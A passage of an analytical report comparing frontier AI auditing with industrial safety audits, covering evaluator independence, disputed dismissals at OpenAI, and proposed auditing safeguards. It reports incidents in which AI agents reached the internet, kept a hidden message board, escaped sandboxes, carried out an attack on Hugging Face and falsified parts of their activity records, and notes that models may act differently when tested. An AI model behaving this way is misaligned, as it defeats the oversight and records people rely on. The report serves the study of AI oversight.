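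Records are only part of the evidence. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, thinks auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents can be as useless as none (quoted in Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*).

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026 a dispute at OpenAI raised doubts about how freely its employees could talk to outside evaluators. The company said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust", and that an investigation had found they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the three had been involved in investigating the Hugging Face attack.

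Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, without giving details, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Their joint letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not explain them further (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

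Outsiders cannot tell from this which account is right. A developer has good reasons to enforce confidentiality, and would probably give evaluators less access if it could not. But even a justified dismissal can make other employees cautious if they do not know which rule their colleague broke. The three researchers said they feared that communications about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety.

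Boeing's delegated engineers faced a more formal barrier because company procedures restricted their contact with the FAA. The OpenAI case is weaker evidence of the same problem because its facts are disputed and nobody has measured whether staff now tell evaluators less.

### Developers as their own judges

Boeing's employees approved much of the 737 MAX on the regulator's behalf. AI developers have even more freedom in judging themselves, because they mostly write the rules too.

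AI developers' safety rules are often too vague for anyone to apply strictly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the frameworks of 12 developers. Many commitments were so loosely worded that outsiders could not easily tell whether a company had kept them. The median score was 18 percent, and a developer that adopted the best practice of each of its competitors would have scored 54 percent.

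The Hugging Face incident also resembles the MAX case, in which a Boeing employee's concerns about MCAS never reached the FAA. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled the server failure in July did not understand why this mattered. OpenAI acknowledged that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signs.

This is strong evidence that a developer can misjudge its own safety without deceiving anyone. It does not show that an outside evaluator would have judged better, since the evaluator might not have seen the team's observations either.

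### Dependence without a fee

The Peanut Corporation chose and paid its private auditor. By contrast, METR, the best-known outside evaluator of AI, does not accept payment for its evaluations, according to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, although developers give it access to their models and let it use them for free. In the Hugging Face investigation, it used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's computing services.

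Refusing a fee removes one source of bias, but METR still needs developers to invite it back. In its report on the attack, METR acknowledged that it knew harsh treatment might discourage companies from bringing in outsiders after future incidents. It said this had affected some drafting, editing and redaction decisions, but that it stood by its conclusions. Few of the auditors in the industrial cases were this frank, and the admission shows that an evaluator can feel pressure from a company that doesn't pay it.

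There is only weak evidence so far that harm results when companies pay their own auditors, but the risk is about to grow. The White House accord and the Illinois law will both create a market in which developers hire their own auditors. Brundage and colleagues warn that competition for these contracts could lead to "rubber stamping". They list other possible payers, including insurers, regulators, business customers and an industry-wide fund, but do not recommend one because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work.

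They think insurers deserve particular attention, because insurers lose money if they underestimate a risk. The Peanut Corporation's history is a reason for caution, since its plant scored 91 out of 100 in an audit that an insurer paid for.

### Arguments with a launch date

The engineers who certified the dam at Brumadinho knew which answer their client wanted. Safety staff at an AI developer are in a similar position because they know when the company hopes to release its next model. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to examine less or to approve a model too early so that it can launch on time.

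There is less public evidence for this weakness than for the others. OpenAI's favorable report on GPT-5.6 came out with the launch, but nothing published shows that the schedule influenced the report's conclusions. OpenAI has also accepted delays after a serious incident. It paused part of the training of its newest models, and in August its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold.

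An auditor could look for better evidence in a developer's records. If safety staff approved ten models, each just before its planned launch, either all ten were ready or staff were approving models to meet the launch date. Drafts and emails could help show which, as they did at Brumadinho. It would be reassuring if the company had postponed a few launches because of safety findings.

### Findings that change nothing

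BP's managers at Texas City received accurate warnings but left many of the hazards in place. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) examined whether AI developers respond better, using 449 outside evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026.

The reports contained 1,120 findings about frontier models. The researchers classified 211 as adverse findings that might indicate a safety hazard under developers' own frameworks, and 179 of these met their criteria for significant risk. For each of the 179, they looked for a specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and attributed to the finding, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model. They found none for 154 (86 percent). They found some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

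The 86 percent may include findings that developers acted on, since a company might fix a fault quietly or announce the fix without crediting the evaluator. If developers had quietly dealt with half of the 154, the share they left alone would fall to 43 percent. Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government testers found problems that developers fixed before release, so some evaluations do have an effect. The study behind the 86 percent figure is strong evidence that the public usually cannot tell whether a developer acted, but only moderate evidence that developers did not act.

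OpenAI's response to the server failure on July 4 is a more direct example of an incomplete corrective action. Staff removed exposed passwords, blocked one route and rebuilt the server, which also erased the message board. This dealt with the failure but not with the agents' tendency to look for ways out, and within days the agents had a new message board.

After the larger incident, OpenAI made more thorough changes. It now requires monitoring on a much wider range of tests and has clearer rules about who can stop a test. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they should pause the activity.

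### Where the comparison fails

A refinery tower changes little between audits, but a developer can replace an AI model within weeks. METR published its review of GPT-5.6 Sol about two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and a different model carried out most of that attack.

Industrial auditors can also use established standards for most equipment, but Krywko reported in September that AI auditors have no agreed standard for a rigorous audit. Two auditors could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same developer without either making a mistake.

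Accident data are also scarce, and AI developers cannot wait for a record of crashes like the one that helped make airliners safe. Singer and colleagues describe the resulting dilemma for lawmakers, who may lock in ineffective rules if they act early or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait.

Counting escapes from sandboxes could partly fill this gap, much as counting kicks could have helped drilling companies judge the risk of a blowout. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of incidents in which agents misbehaved at major AI companies, and has asked developers to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst. But a simple count would be misleading, because a developer that searches 141,000 records will find more incidents than one that searches none. Regulators would need to know how thoroughly each company had searched, or they could repeat the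 mistake of rating Davis-Besse a good performer.

A model may also act differently when it detects a test, a problem that inspectors of pumps and valves do not have.

### Complete records and repeatable tests

Some of an AI auditor's work could be easier than an industrial inspector's. Most of Piper Alpha's equipment sank, so investigators had to infer what had happened. By contrast, Anthropic could reread months of test runs, and OpenAI could run its monitors on records of the attack to see what they would have caught.

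AI tests are also easier to repeat than food tests, because a second evaluator can give an exact copy of a model the same task a thousand times. This would make it easier to use repeat measurements, which helped make pollution audits in Gujarat more honest.

Both advantages depend on the developer. METR could not run new tests on the main model behind the attack because OpenAI had deactivated it. The records of the agents' activity were slightly incomplete, and agents had falsified small parts of at least 7 percent of them. Even complete records help little if nobody reads them. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that the company responsible for an incident may hold the only evidence and have no reason to review it until an outsider reports a problem. Anthropic's first incident had gone unnoticed since April.

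### Whether the proposed safeguards would help

Researchers have proposed paying auditors centrally, creating a body to oversee them, letting their conclusions expire, and interviewing developers' staff. The industrial evidence supports each proposal to some extent, usually in combination with other measures.

Central payment has the best evidence, but it was tested only as part of the Gujarat package, which also included random assignment and repeat measurements. Funding should not be a serious obstacle. A levy of 0.01 percent on a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion would raise $2 million, roughly the cost of one or two moderately deep audits. Random assignment would be harder. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialized organizations employ only a few hundred people to evaluate frontier AI. If only two or three groups can do an audit, the developer will know them all, and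 each group will expect to work with that developer again.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI auditors be overseen by a body like the one that supervises the auditors of American public companies, with the power to withdraw accreditation. That power has little effect if nobody checks the audits, as Gujarat's old system showed. Medicare's repeat surveys of hospitals are a better model, since they showed how often the accreditor had missed serious deficiencies. An AI overseer could find out how often each auditor misses serious problems by repeating a random share of its tests.

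AI models change quickly, which can make an audit's conclusions out of date. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind each conclusion and withdraw it automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. Such a rule might have helped with the 737 MAX, where Boeing made MCAS more powerful without updating the system's safety assessment. But the rule only works if someone notices the change. Outsiders can run automatic checks on a public chatbot, but for an internal model they would depend on the developer or someone inside the company. The rule also works badly if audits are slow. If an audit takes three months and the model changes every six weeks, the conclusion will be out of date before the auditor publishes it.

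Staff interviews have a good record of finding problems. Two months before the explosion at the Texas City refinery, the Telos consultants reported that employees feared a catastrophe. But the refinery kept running, so interviews need to come with a way to force a response. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators take serious unresolved concerns to the developer's board and eventually to a government body. They also want developers to publish which recommendations they will adopt.

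Evaluators who work inside a developer for months could interview more people, but might grow too close to them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", according to Krywko. The resident inspectors at Davis-Besse failed mainly by not recognizing the danger and by assuming the company would clean the lid. Embedded AI evaluators could make the same mistakes, so they would need specialist knowledge and a habit of checking repairs, as well as independence.

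A more basic objection is that AI companies could copy industrial auditing and get only paperwork. Brundage and colleagues themselves warn that audits could become a "checkbox exercise". An auditor could confirm that a developer has a monitoring policy, a trained response team and a signed test plan without learning that nobody had switched on the monitor for the most dangerous tests. More interviews, records and accreditation rules could make this worse by giving auditors more documents to collect.

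The objection is persuasive against audits that only compare documents with a standard, but weaker when someone tries to make the safeguards fail, as the METR employee did at Anthropic in March. To check that a developer's monitoring works as documented, an auditor could, for example, have an agent attempt a harmless but forbidden action during a real test, then time how long the developer takes to notice and stop it.
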